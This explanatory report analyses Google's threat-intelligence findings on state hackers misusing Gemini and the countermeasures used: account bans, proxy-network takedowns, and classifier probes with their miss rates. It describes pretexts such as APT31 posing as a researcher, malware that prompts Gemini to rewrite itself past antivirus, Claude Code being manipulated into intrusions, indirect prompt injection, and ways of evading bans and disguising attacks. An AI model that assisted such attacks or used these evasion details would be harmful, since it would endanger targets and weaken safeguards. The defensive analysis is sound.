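# Google's countermeasures against Gemini misuse and the claim that AI will favor defenders

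## What Google reported in February 2026

Gemini is Google's family of large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code in response to prompts. Its users include criminals and government-backed hackers. Many of their requests look ordinary, such as translating text, summarizing what is online about a company, or debugging a program. Google tries to find these users, block them, and make Gemini less useful to others who would misuse it. It also builds AI tools that help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers get to them. People disagree about whether AI will ultimately help defenders more than attackers.

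Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) watches for misuse and tracks and disrupts state-backed hackers, serious criminals and covert influence campaigns. It publishes what it learns about AI and threat actors (anyone who carries out hostile activity online) in a recurring report, the AI Threat Tracker. The February 12, 2026 edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), mostly covers the last quarter of 2025 and updates the November 2025 edition.

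GTIG could study what particular accounts asked Gemini, how often they came back, and whether the model complied. It also collected deceptive emails, fake websites, and samples of malware (malicious software) from real operations. By late 2025 it was finding more links between these two sources of evidence, and could sometimes trace a threat actor from a question put to Gemini to an attack. GTIG could mostly only infer what the same people asked another company's model from the evidence that turned up afterwards.

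In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist (2026), sorted the report's contents into five categories: distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another; the use of AI in otherwise familiar hacking operations; experiments with agents, AI systems that carry out many steps toward a goal with little human direction; malware that calls on Gemini while it runs; and a black market in AI services for criminals. Malware and black-market services reach a model through an API, a channel by which one program uses another. They need an API key, a secret code that lets a program use the model, with the use billed to the key's owner. The unauthorized distillation came from private companies and researchers. GTIG had seen no direct attack on the models themselves by the state-linked groups it tracks.

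### The stages of an attack

In simple terms, an intrusion into a computer network has five stages: research on the target, first contact, the break-in, movement inside the network, and theft. A language model can help with each stage in a different way.

Attackers start with research because they need names, email addresses, job roles and some idea of who has access to what. Most of this is public, but collecting it by hand is slow, and a language model can condense it in minutes. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to look up major cybersecurity and defense companies, as well as specific technical jobs and their salaries. A real recruiter might look up the same things, and GTIG acknowledges that such activity blurs the line between professional research and reconnaissance.

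Attackers usually make first contact by phishing, which means sending a message that tricks its recipient into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Bad grammar and odd phrasing used to give many of these messages away, and a model removes both. The Iranian group APT42 also gave Gemini a target's biography and had it devise a persona or scenario that would draw the person into a reply. GTIG also describes a slower variant, "rapport-building phishing", in which a model helps keep up a believable conversation over many messages before the harmful file arrives.

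A stolen password may be enough to break in. Otherwise the attacker needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit, which is the code or procedure that uses it. The software's maker releases a patch to remove the vulnerability, but the patch protects only the systems on which someone has installed it. A model can explain publicly known vulnerabilities, write and correct code, and interpret test results. The Chinese group APT31 told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out Hexstrike, a toolkit that connects AI models to hacking tools, and directed the model to analyze test results against specific targets in the United States. The tests concerned remote code execution (running one's own commands on someone else's machine), SQL injection (slipping database commands in through a web form) and ways around the firewalls that screen web traffic.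 GTIG does not mention any break-in that followed.

An attacker who controls one machine usually wants to control others. This requires a hidden channel for sending commands and a working knowledge of tools and systems that may be new to the attacker. A model can explain these tools and systems and help troubleshoot them. In activity that GTIG believes was likely the work of the Chinese group APT41, the user repeatedly pasted in the instruction pages of open-source tools and asked for explanations and usage examples.

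The last stage is data theft, which requires scripts that find valuable files, package them and send them out. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists theft among the stages at which state-sponsored actors used Gemini, but its report does not describe any case in detail. The report gives the most detail on research, first contact with targets and writing code. In nearly all of these cases, Gemini speeds up work that a competent hacker could already do.

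### The groups and what they did

The report names seven groups that used Gemini to support hacking operations, identifying them by analysts' labels. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a capable group that pursues its targets over a long time. UNC stands for "uncategorized" and marks a cluster of activity that analysts have not yet merged into a better-known group, even when they are confident which country it comes from.

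| Group | Country Google links it to | Use of Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| UNC6418 | None (unattributed) | Searching for account credentials and email addresses |
| Temp.HEX | China | Compiling details on individuals, some in Pakistan, and on separatist organizations |
| APT31 | China | Analyzing vulnerabilities and planning tests against US targets |
| UNC795 | China | Fixing code, research, building a tool to audit code |
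| APT41 (link "likely") | China | Explaining tools, troubleshooting, translating code |
| APT42 | Iran | Researching targets, inventing personas, translation, developing malware |
| UNC2970 | North Korea | Profiling defense and cybersecurity firms, their jobs and salaries |

The evidence that Gemini use fed into an attack varies by group. It is most direct for UNC6418, which searched for particular email addresses and credentials. Shortly afterwards, GTIG saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector. The link is weaker for Temp.HEX, which The Record's news story on the report, *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding*, used as an example. GTIG found that the group later included similar targets in Pakistan in a campaign, but saw no direct targeting as a result of the research. GTIG's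 information on UNC795 is mainly about its habits. The group used Gemini several days a week for help with code and research, and the model declined its attempts to create capabilities that break Google's rules.

Even in the UNC6418 case, it is unclear how much Gemini contributed. GTIG could observe that the group questioned Gemini before sending the emails, but nobody outside the group knows what it would have done without the model. It might have found the same addresses in an afternoon with a search engine.

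Malware that uses Gemini raises a different problem because no person is sending the prompts. In September 2025 GTIG found samples of malware it calls HONESTCUE. Once HONESTCUE runs on a victim's computer, it sends a fixed prompt to Gemini through the API and receives source code. It then compiles that code in memory, and the resulting program downloads and launches another piece of malware. This method leaves none of the final malicious code on the disk, where security software might look for it. The prompts ask for a short program that downloads a file and runs it. Plenty of legitimate software does that, and GTIG judges that the prompt would be unlikely to seem malicious without context. GTIG suspects that HONESTCUE comes from a single developer or small group of modest skill, still testing the idea.

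The report also covers misuse of other companies' AI tools. COINBAIT, a phishing kit that GTIG identified in November 2025, is a ready-made fake website that imitates a major cryptocurrency exchange to collect customers' login details. Its makers apparently built it with Lovable AI, another company's tool for generating websites. Part of the evidence is that the code contains the wordy progress messages typical of AI-written programs. GTIG ties some of the activity to UNC5356, a financially motivated group. Google can warn others about such kits but cannot close accounts on another company's platform.

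### Google's assessment

Overall, GTIG had not yet seen state-linked hackers or influence campaigns gain "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape." Language models had made government-backed groups more productive and had become essential to them for technical research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages quickly.

GTIG also found that actors from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and propaganda, some of it for printed posters, and that influence campaigns used Gemini for articles, images and code. It had not found the Gemini-generated material in circulation, and it saw no sign that anyone had successfully automated a campaign. Criminals were struggling to develop their own models. Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI for writing malware, ran on several commercial products, including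 Gemini.

The report describes threat actors as "beginning to show interest" in agents. It says GTIG had found a tool, AutoGPT, advertised as offering autonomous agents, but had no evidence of these capabilities being used in real attacks. Six days later, Hultquist wrote that actors like APT31 were already using agentic capabilities to automate reconnaissance and scale their operations. The two statements are compatible only if "breakthrough" is a high standard. An attacker can save weeks of labor and reach many more victims without fundamentally altering the threat landscape.

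The assessment, published in February 2026, is also dated, since it reflects what Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) could see at the end of 2025. GTIG's May edition already described attackers' transition to the "industrial-scale application" of generative models, and the November edition is titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

### The countermeasures, and a larger claim

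In *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI*, the short announcement that accompanied the report, Google said it had disabled accounts and strengthened both its security controls and the Gemini models. These safeguards rely on two mechanisms, refusals and classifiers. In a refusal, the model declines a request that breaks its rules. In April 2025, Google Cloud reported that Gemini helped attackers with neutral tasks such as summaries and simple code, but gave safety responses to more elaborate or openly malicious requests. A classifier is a separate model that labels a prompt, an answer or an account's activity as allowed or suspicious.

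The February report itself describes a longer set of measures:

- Google disables the assets of a threat actor, meaning the accounts, cloud or AI projects and other resources that it has traced to that actor.
- It exploits the attackers' own lapses in secrecy to disrupt their wider campaigns.
- Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, uses what GTIG observes to improve the classifiers.
- DeepMind uses the same observations to change Gemini itself, so that it refuses similar requests in future.
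- Against unauthorized distillation, Google looks for suspicious patterns of use and applies real-time defenses that can make the copied model worse.
- It treats such copying as a breach of its terms of service and may respond with takedowns and legal action.
- It disabled all the accounts and AI projects that it had identified as belonging to Xanthorox.
- Its advertising and Safe Browsing teams help to block shared Gemini chats that contain malicious instructions, and to stop attackers from promoting them.
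- GTIG gives registered users a free collection of technical traces from the attacks, so that other organizations can search their own systems for them.
- Google uses an AI agent, Big Sleep, to look for unknown vulnerabilities, and is experimenting with a second, CodeMender, that repairs them.

By May 2026, Google was summarizing its protection of Gemini as three measures: classifiers, protections inside the model, and disabling malicious accounts. All three work only when the attacker uses a Google service. In its summary of the November 2025 edition, Google Cloud acknowledged that there are "no direct mitigations" to keep threat actors from developing their own AI tools.

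Big Sleep and CodeMender are different because a repaired flaw is closed to every attacker, whichever model they use. The security conference CYBERSEC lists Shane Huntley as chief technology officer and senior director of Google's threat intelligence organization. In March 2026, he said that AI may prove to be defenders' biggest advantage in the long run. *Google’s Approach to Security in the Age of AI*, a sponsored page on Nikkei Asia, summarizes an earlier talk in which he said that attackers have had the upper hand because a defender must protect everything while an attacker needs only one gap, but that AI may change this.

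## How Google traces misuse to hacking groups and disables their accounts

Before Google can disable a hacking group's accounts, it has to find them among those of ordinary Gemini users. Hackers do not sign up under their own names, and much of what they type could come from a student, a recruiter or a system administrator. In its November 2025 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described a China-linked group that told Gemini it was competing in a "capture-the-flag" contest, a hacking competition with practice targets. GTIG noted that the same prompts would have been harmless coming from a real contestant.

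The text of a prompt is rarely enough to identify a hacker, so Google needs evidence about who is asking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people ask Gemini about jobs at defense companies in one month, and that 20 of them work for a hacking group. A filter that catches all 20 and wrongly flags only one honest user in a thousand would still flag about 1,000 honest users, or 50 for every hacker.

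### From a signal to a group

Much of that evidence comes from outside Gemini. Google said in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) that it tracks government-backed hackers and their infrastructure, such as servers and domain names, through many technical signals, and compares those signals with activity on its own platforms. If GTIG knows from an earlier break-in that a group controls a certain server, and someone signs in to Gemini from that server, the account comes under suspicion. Analysts then review the account's prompts with help from a language model.

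Google does not list the signals, and a list would show attackers what to hide. The signals may include sign-in addresses, recovery phone numbers and payment details, but this is a guess.

With this method, Google found groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini, including more than ten backed by Iran. Google looked at activity associated with groups it already knew, so it could have missed a group that nobody tracks or a known one using new equipment. The true number of groups may therefore be higher.

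Gemini's refusals are another signal. Google Threat Intelligence Group said in February 2026 that the hacking groups' activity had triggered safety responses. One refusal is weak evidence, since curious or careless users get them too, but a long run of them gives analysts a reason to look at an account. It is unclear whether refusals prompted any of these investigations or analysts found them later in the logs.

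Malware can also lead Google to an account. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that GTIG found in June 2025, prompted Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognize it. Its author had left an API key in the program, and Google can presumably look up which project a Gemini key belongs to. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX but did not link them to a known group.

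MuddyWater, an Iranian state-sponsored group that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) also calls TEMP.Zagros, exposed details of its own operation when it asked Gemini for help with a script. The script waited for encrypted requests, decrypted them and carried out the commands inside. The group had left the domain name of its command server and the encryption key in the code. A defender who has the domain name can block the server and search network records for infected machines that contacted it. The key may also let the defender read captured traffic. GTIG said the slip helped it disrupt the wider campaign but did not say which of these steps it took.

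The February 2026 edition has almost the same sentence about disrupting campaigns through the attackers' "operational security failures", but gives no example. MuddyWater's script is the clearest published case of such a failure.

GTIG can be confident that an account belongs to a particular group and still not know which government is behind the group. Google also published an updated naming system for threat actors on July 24, 2026, so a group in the February edition may have a different name in later ones.

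### UNC6418, Temp.HEX and UNC2970

UNC6418 is one such group, with no known sponsor, and its activity is what Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) could trace furthest. GTIG observed that the group looked up accounts with Gemini and then targeted every one of them in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine. Google disabled the assets associated with the activity.

This evidence is strong because the match is exact. Many groups send phishing messages to people in Ukraine, so an overlap of one or two addresses would mean little. An unrelated party would be much less likely to attack every account in a set soon after someone else researched it, though this could happen if, for instance, all the addresses were listed on one public web page. GTIG did not publish the number of accounts, which would help in judging how likely a coincidence is.

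GTIG also gave no dates. It may have noticed the searches first and then seen the phishing begin, in which case Google had a chance to warn the targets. Or it may have started from the phishing, traced it back to a Gemini account and found the searches in the account's history. The ban would then have come too late for that campaign and could only hinder the next one. GTIG does not say whether Google, which runs Gmail, saw the phishing messages arrive there, or whether Gemini found any of the credentials the group wanted.

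The link is weaker for Temp.HEX, which used other AI tools as well as Gemini for its research. The targets in Pakistan that it later added to its campaign were only similar to the people it had looked up, a much weaker match than identical accounts. A group ordered to spy on people in Pakistan would research and attack them even if the research didn't help the attack. The similarity is also too general to show whose Gemini account it was, so GTIG presumably had other grounds for the attribution.

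GTIG reports no later attack by UNC2970 that matches the queries. The group's fake recruiters asked Gemini about jobs and salaries, as real recruiters do, so their prompts would not necessarily have looked suspicious. GTIG must have identified the group mainly from other evidence, most likely a connection between the account and infrastructure it had already traced to the group. The February edition does not give that evidence, so outsiders cannot check it.

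Google disabled assets in all three cases, so it evidently does not wait for proof that a group's use of Gemini led to an attack. That is reasonable if the ban depends on who the user is, since a salary search that is routine for a recruiter is preparation for a deception when UNC2970 runs it. But such a policy depends on accurate attribution. If GTIG mistook a real recruiter for UNC2970, it would be unlikely to notice the error from that person's prompts.

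### Banning at once or watching longer

Once GTIG has linked an account to a group, Google can close it immediately or leave it open for a while to study it. The AI Threat Tracker gives no rule for this choice, and both options have drawbacks.

An immediate ban ends Gemini's help, but the group also learns that Google has recognized it. The group may then change its servers and habits, which makes its next account harder to find. Google also loses a source of information. If it had closed MuddyWater's account after the first suspicious prompt, the group might never have pasted in the script that contained its domain name and key.

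Watching an account instead of disabling it mainly puts the group's targets at risk. As long as UNC6418's account stayed open, the group could keep looking for people to attack. Waiting is easiest to justify when the model gives the group little help and the prompts reveal something Google can use, such as a list of addresses whose owners it can warn. It is harder to justify when the group is getting working attack code. There is also little reason to wait when the account asks only about salaries, since Google would learn little from a few more weeks of those prompts.

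Google could also leave an account open while Gemini refuses the harmful requests. This would fit the record of UNC795, a frequent user whose rule-breaking requests Gemini declined. However, analysts could have compiled the same record from old logs after a ban, without watching the account live. The published cases do not show that Google knowingly left any account open.

Google seems to have acted fairly early in one later case. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an alleged China-linked espionage group used Gemini to design a system that would automatically carry out the early steps of an intrusion, including port scanning (checking what services a computer exposes to the network). The group only got as far as trying to build the system, and Google disabled the assets tied to the effort. By acting at that stage, Google lost the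 chance to see whom the group meant to attack, but Gemini did not help the group finish the tool.

### What a ban removes

Banning an account or project also cuts off anything that depends on it, which can work well against malware that calls Gemini. PROMPTFLUX had its Gemini API key written into the program, so disabling that key should stop every copy that uses it from calling Gemini.

The developers of PROMPTSPY, a later program that gives its operators control of a victim's Android phone, can send infected phones a new Gemini key through the channel that carries their other commands, without reinstalling anything. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group took this design as a sign that the developers had expected defenders to block parts of their system. Google disabled the assets linked to PROMPTSPY, but a replacement key could in principle restore the connection to Gemini.

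A banned group keeps the code, translations and target lists it saved, as well as what it learned. It can also use other companies' models, as Temp.HEX was already doing. The Russian group APT28 attacked targets in Ukraine with malware that got its commands from Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, into trying to break into roughly 30 targets. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reported that another China-linked group had used several models to write exploits and phishing messages and to fix errors.

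If one provider bans a group that already works this way, the group can send more of its questions to the others. Some attackers may not need a provider at all. SiliconANGLE reported that UNC6508, an alleged China-linked group, was suspected of running open-weight models, which anyone can download, inside cloud systems it had broken into. AI companies that monitor their own services do not see those prompts and have no account to close.

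Outsiders can't easily tell whether a ban has kept a group off Gemini. In January 2025 Google attributed over 30 percent of the Gemini use by Iranian hacking groups to APT42. In November 2025 GTIG said that it had disabled APT42's accounts, and in February 2026 it again described APT42 using Gemini. The group appears to have returned, but some or all of this activity may have taken place before the ban, because the February edition mostly covers the last quarter of 2025 and the November edition came out on November 5.

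### How banned users can return

The May 2026 edition has more direct evidence of how groups try to keep their access. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) saw UNC6201, a China-linked group, try to use a publicly available script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The script is supposed to handle the whole process, including CAPTCHAs and text-message verification codes. Cancelling immediately presumably lets the user keep a trial period without paying. GTIG says the method gives attackers large-scale access to high-end AI and protects their work from account bans.

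Another Chinese cluster, UNC5673, uses a relay program that combines several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so that its members can share them and split the cost. GTIG says the cluster overlaps notably with Temp.HEX and has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia.

Pooling accounts makes each ban less damaging. A group with one account has to stop when it loses that account. If a relay spreads the work evenly over 20 accounts, losing one removes only a twentieth of the group's capacity, and a script can register a replacement. Each account also carries only a twentieth of the prompts, so a pattern that would stand out in one long history is harder to see. Attackers can add "anti-detect" browsers, which make it hard for a website to tell that different accounts share a device or that a user is automated. They can also buy or steal other people's accounts.

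GTIG does not say that either group had lost accounts and then regained access. It describes UNC6201's use of the script only as an attempt. The evidence shows that groups were preparing for bans, or at least using tools that would make bans less disruptive.

GTIG advises AI companies to look for the network traces of the relay services. A company that recognizes a relay can examine the accounts behind it together, which removes some of the advantage of splitting work across accounts. But relay programs also have legitimate users, and GTIG says the risks arise when someone uses these tools maliciously.

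Automated checks for linked accounts make mistakes, too. *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) describes a developer whose account Google disabled in late November 2026. The notice said that the account seemed to be one of a set created or used together to break Google's rules, and that a bot might have created it. The developer had left the account idle for a long time and then activated a trial, which set off the fraud detection. He had the account back by the next day, and Google said that the suspension had nothing to do with his use of its AI products. Still, many developers had begun to ask whether they could lose their email, files and photos by using Gemini. A stricter filter would stop more of the accounts that UNC6201's script creates, but it would probably also lock out more legitimate users.

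### Sharing the evidence

Google also shares some of its findings so that others can act where it cannot. The free collection from February contains "indicators of compromise", which are technical traces such as the domain name of a command server, an internet address, or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. An organization that finds a match in its own records may discover an intrusion it had missed.

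Indicators are most useful in the later stages of an attack. When UNC2970 asks Gemini about salaries at a defense company, it leaves no trace on that company's network. Indicators also go out of date, because an attacker can register a new domain or alter a file to change its fingerprint. The code that HONESTCUE gets from Gemini leaves no file to fingerprint, although the program that requests it may still be recognizable.

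Google Threat Intelligence Group says only that it works with law enforcement "when appropriate". The February edition does not mention a referral for any of the seven groups. Hackers who work for their own government and stay in their own country are very unlikely to be arrested in any case.

### The IPIDEA proxy network

Google can also act against services that many hacking groups share. Two weeks before the February report, it took action against IPIDEA, a residential proxy network, which sells access to home internet connections. Such networks depend on software hidden in apps or in devices such as streaming boxes. A device that runs the software becomes an "exit node", which means that customers' traffic passes through it and appears to come from that household. This makes hackers harder to trace, because a company that checks where a login came from sees a home connection instead of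 a server it could link to them.

According to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*, GTIG saw more than 550 of the groups it tracks use IPIDEA exit nodes in one week of January 2026, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. The groups used the network to access victims' cloud software and internal systems, and to try a few common passwords on many accounts, a technique called password spraying. GTIG does not mention AI services among these uses, but the network would also disguise the origin of sign-ins to Gemini.

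Google took legal action to seize the domains that controlled the devices and set up automatic protection for Android users, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). It also took down domains that advertised the service and worked with the internet companies Cloudflare, Spur and Lumen. iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reported that the operation had reduced IPIDEA's pool of available devices by millions, but that figure does not show how many of the 550 groups lost their cover, or for how long.

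Google was cautious about how long the effect would last. In a statement quoted in *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (Fisher, 2026), it said that the industry was growing quickly and that its providers overlapped considerably. By July, Google had seen that operators who lose devices start buying capacity from competitors and in effect become resellers, so their customers may hardly notice the change (*Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks*, Google, 2026).

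In the same post, Google announced action against a second network, NetNut, in coordination with the FBI, Lumen and others. Google estimated that NetNut had at least two million devices, and in one week of June Google saw 316 clusters of hacking activity using suspected NetNut exit nodes. This time Google could also disable accounts, because NetNut was using Google services to control its malware. Google shared technical details with law enforcement, research firms and other platforms, and concluded that lasting disruption would require action against several connected providers.

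Some hackers can do without a commercial network. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that the Chinese group APT27 had used Gemini to speed up development of a program that was probably meant to manage the group's own relay network. The program was set to pass traffic through three intermediate devices, and it supported devices including home routers and mobile Wi-Fi units.

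## How Google uses its findings to strengthen classifiers and refusals

Google DeepMind updates Gemini's classifiers and refusals using what Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) learns from the hacking groups it catches. These safeguards apply to every user, and they are the only protection against a group that returns with new accounts until analysts recognize it again.

### The model and the classifiers around it

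Refusals come from the model's training. Developers usually collect requests that break their rules, pair each one with the reply they want, and train the model to make that reply more likely. They may also have people or another AI model rate its answers, and train it to produce more answers like the ones that score well. The model has no built-in list of forbidden requests, so it may refuse a harmful request that nobody foresaw, and it may also comply with a forbidden one because the wording is new to it.

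Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training methods are not robust enough to stop misuse on their own. Google therefore adds classifiers.

The simplest classifier is a second language model that reads and classifies the prompt. If it is about as capable as the first model, it can double the cost of every request. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a cheaper kind of classifier, called a probe. As Gemini processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that reflect, among other things, what the prompt is about. A probe is a small program trained to detect patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany requests for attacks. Because Gemini computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little cost. Google has put such probes into the public versions of Gemini.

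Companies that build their own products on Gemini get further filters. Google Cloud's documentation describes some that customers cannot change and others, for common types of harm, that they can make more or less sensitive.

Google can also change a classifier more easily than it can change the model. It can retrain a classifier without affecting Gemini's answers to the requests that the classifier lets through. Training Gemini further can change its behavior on unrelated requests, so Google has more to test before release.

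### From a hacking case to a safeguard

Suppose GTIG confirms that a hacking group used an account, and finds a request for password-stealing code in the account's history. The history probably also contains translations and ordinary programming questions. If Google labeled all of it malicious, a classifier trained on those labels would start to flag translations, so a person or program has to decide which parts were harmful.

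*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes how another AI company, Reflection AI, does this. A language model splits each conversation into pieces, each containing one request, action or explanation. It then answers a fixed set of questions about how the company's rules apply to each piece, taking into account what came earlier in the conversation. Under these rules, writing a patch is always harmless and stealing passwords is always harmful, while scanning a network is harmful only if the purpose is malicious. If the answer remains uncertain, the model leaves the piece unlabeled.

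A few confirmed cases are too few to train a classifier, so developers add other examples. Kramár and colleagues used attack requests that cybersecurity experts had collected and labeled, along with artificial conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious. They also needed harmless examples that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Without these, a classifier could learn to flag any mention of hacking.

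During training, the probe gives each example a score between 0 and 1, and a program adjusts the probe to bring the scores closer to the labels. The developers then choose a threshold above which a prompt counts as suspicious. Finally, they run the probe on prompts it has never processed and count the attacks it missed and the harmless requests it flagged.

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) says that its findings feed into product development and can lead to changes in the classifiers and the model, and DeepMind's researchers have described how they train and test their probes. It is unclear whether prompts from a group such as UNC795 ever become training examples. Kramár and colleagues do not mention GTIG's cases among their sources of data. GTIG may instead describe a group's methods to experts, who then write new examples. That might work better, because a classifier trained on one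 group's exact prompts could miss the same request in other words.

Google has said less about the refusals. GTIG does not describe the training or say how much more often Gemini now refuses.

### What Google has tested

For details on how Google protects Gemini, the February report refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), which introduces a white paper by Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. Both deal with a threat to Gemini's users, whereas UNC795 and APT31 were themselves the users. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads for someone else, such as an email that Gemini is summarizing for its recipient. The instruction might tell Gemini to hand over the recipient's private data.

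Google DeepMind used an automated system to generate many such attacks, then trained Gemini on them to ignore the hidden instruction and carry out the user's original request. This made the attacks succeed less often without much effect on normal tasks, though DeepMind says no model is completely immune. The same training would do little against APT31, because the group typed its requests itself and the training teaches Gemini to follow the user's own request.

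One of DeepMind's findings does apply to misuse. Several defenses that worked well against a fixed set of attacks were much less effective against attacks adapted to them. A company could therefore overestimate its safeguards if it tests them only on old prompts.

Kramár and colleagues tested misuse detection by comparing various probes with Gemini models used as classifiers. The table gives the error rates of the probe they selected for further experiments and of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

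| Test prompts | Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations over several messages | Wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that develop over several messages | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
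| Attacks that an AI model reworded as a disguise | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Both classifiers rarely flagged ordinary requests and caught more than nine in ten attacks made in a single short request. They did worse on attacks that developed over several messages, which is how a real hacker is likely to work, and worse still on disguised attacks. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting.

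The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8 percent of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, at a small fraction of the cost of running Flash on everything. However, the margins of error were wide, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.

Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, which became generally available in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a Google post by Dragan and Popa (2026), describes the model's protections. According to a summary of the post, Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, in Google's internal evaluations the model refuses dangerous requests, such as requests to write exploit code. Three further checks run in real time. The first examines the request together with the earlier conversation. The second uses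 components inside the model to detect harmful inputs that look innocent, which sounds like a probe. The third continuously monitors the model's reasoning and can stop a conversation that becomes problematic.

The summary also reports that Argon followed hidden instructions in web pages, code or emails in 0.7 percent of tests. This figure measures resistance to prompt injection, but it is easy to misread as the share of hackers' requests that succeed.

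Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates misuse safeguards separately for "coverage", presumably how much prohibited use they respond to, and for robustness against adversaries. Each evaluation has a part on cybersecurity. Separating the two is sensible, because a single average would have hidden that the older probe missed 9 percent of plain attack requests and 42 percent of disguised ones.

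### How false flags come to outnumber true ones

Attackers are rare, which makes their accounts hard to identify from prompts alone and also limits a classifier that judges single prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send Gemini 100 million prompts a day and 1,000 of them are malicious. Suppose also that a classifier catches 95 percent of the malicious prompts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

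The classifier raises 950 correct flags. The other 99,999,000 prompts produce about 100,000 false ones. The share of correct flags is therefore 950 / (950 + 99,999), or about 0.94 percent. An analyst who opened flagged prompts at random would read more than 100, on average, to find one attack.

Catching more attacks would barely change this. Even if the classifier caught all 1,000, only about one in every 101 flags would be correct. Cutting false flags helps far more. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.001 percent of harmless prompts, it would raise about 1,000 false flags a day, and nearly half of all its flags would be correct. At 0.7 percent, the selected probe's rate on ordinary coding requests, it would raise about 700,000 false flags a day.

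When choosing their threshold, Kramár and colleagues deliberately let some attacks through to avoid bothering other users. They minimized a weighted average of the error rates, with a weight of 50 for errors on ordinary requests and 5 for missed attacks. A lower threshold that wrongly flags another 1% of ordinary requests is therefore worthwhile only if it catches more than another 10% of attacks.

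The harm from a false flag also depends on what the system does with it. If every flag blocked the request, Gemini would refuse about 100,000 harmless requests a day in the invented example. If a flag only triggers a second, more careful check, most of those users would not notice. Suppose the second check keeps 90 percent of the correct flags and clears 99 percent of the false ones. That leaves 855 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so 46 percent are correct. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a harmless prompt that misleads the first classifier is more likely than most to mislead the second.

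### UNC795 and APT31

UNC795 is the clearest published case of refusals working. Gemini declined the group's requests that openly broke the rules, but Google Threat Intelligence Group says UNC795 still relied heavily on Gemini throughout its attacks. This other use continued until Google disabled UNC795's assets.

GTIG does not say how many requests Gemini refused, or whether the group later got what it wanted by rephrasing them. Both facts would help in judging the safeguards. A refusal leaves a record, but a harmful request that gets past both the classifiers and the model looks like any other answered request, so Google can count such misses only if analysts go back and read the account's history.

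APT31's claim to be a security researcher caused a different problem. Gemini cannot check a user's profession, and real researchers look for the same flaws. The group's requests concerned specific targets in the United States, which was a clue but not proof, because companies also give specific targets to the people they hire to test their defenses. Those testers have the owner's permission, but a prompt cannot prove that the owner gave it.

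GTIG does not say which of APT31's requests, if any, Gemini refused. DeepMind could use the case to train Gemini to give less weight to what users say about themselves. That would make the pretext less useful, but it would also make it less helpful for honest researchers to explain what their work is for.

### HONESTCUE and the limits of judging one prompt

HONESTCUE, the malware that gets part of its code from Gemini, gives a classifier even less evidence of misuse because its fixed prompts look harmless out of context. One prompt that Google Threat Intelligence Group found is only a request for a program that prints a greeting, presumably as a test.

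Suppose Gemini receives the same request 1,000 times in a week, 999 times from developers and once from malware. A classifier that sees only the text must classify all 1,000 the same way, so it either lets the malware's request through or blocks the developers' requests too. More training examples or a more capable classifier would not help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the requests apart.

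Some of that information may be in the account. A developer who asks for a short program will often come back with an error message or a change. Requests made with an API key inside malware might instead be identical, come from many unrelated computers, and have no follow-up. Google could also find the key by searching Gemini's records for the fixed prompts, which GTIG had from samples of the malware. Such a search could miss some of the activity, since GTIG saw small changes across many samples. GTIG does not say whether Google did this, and its description of HONESTCUE does not mention a disabled key.

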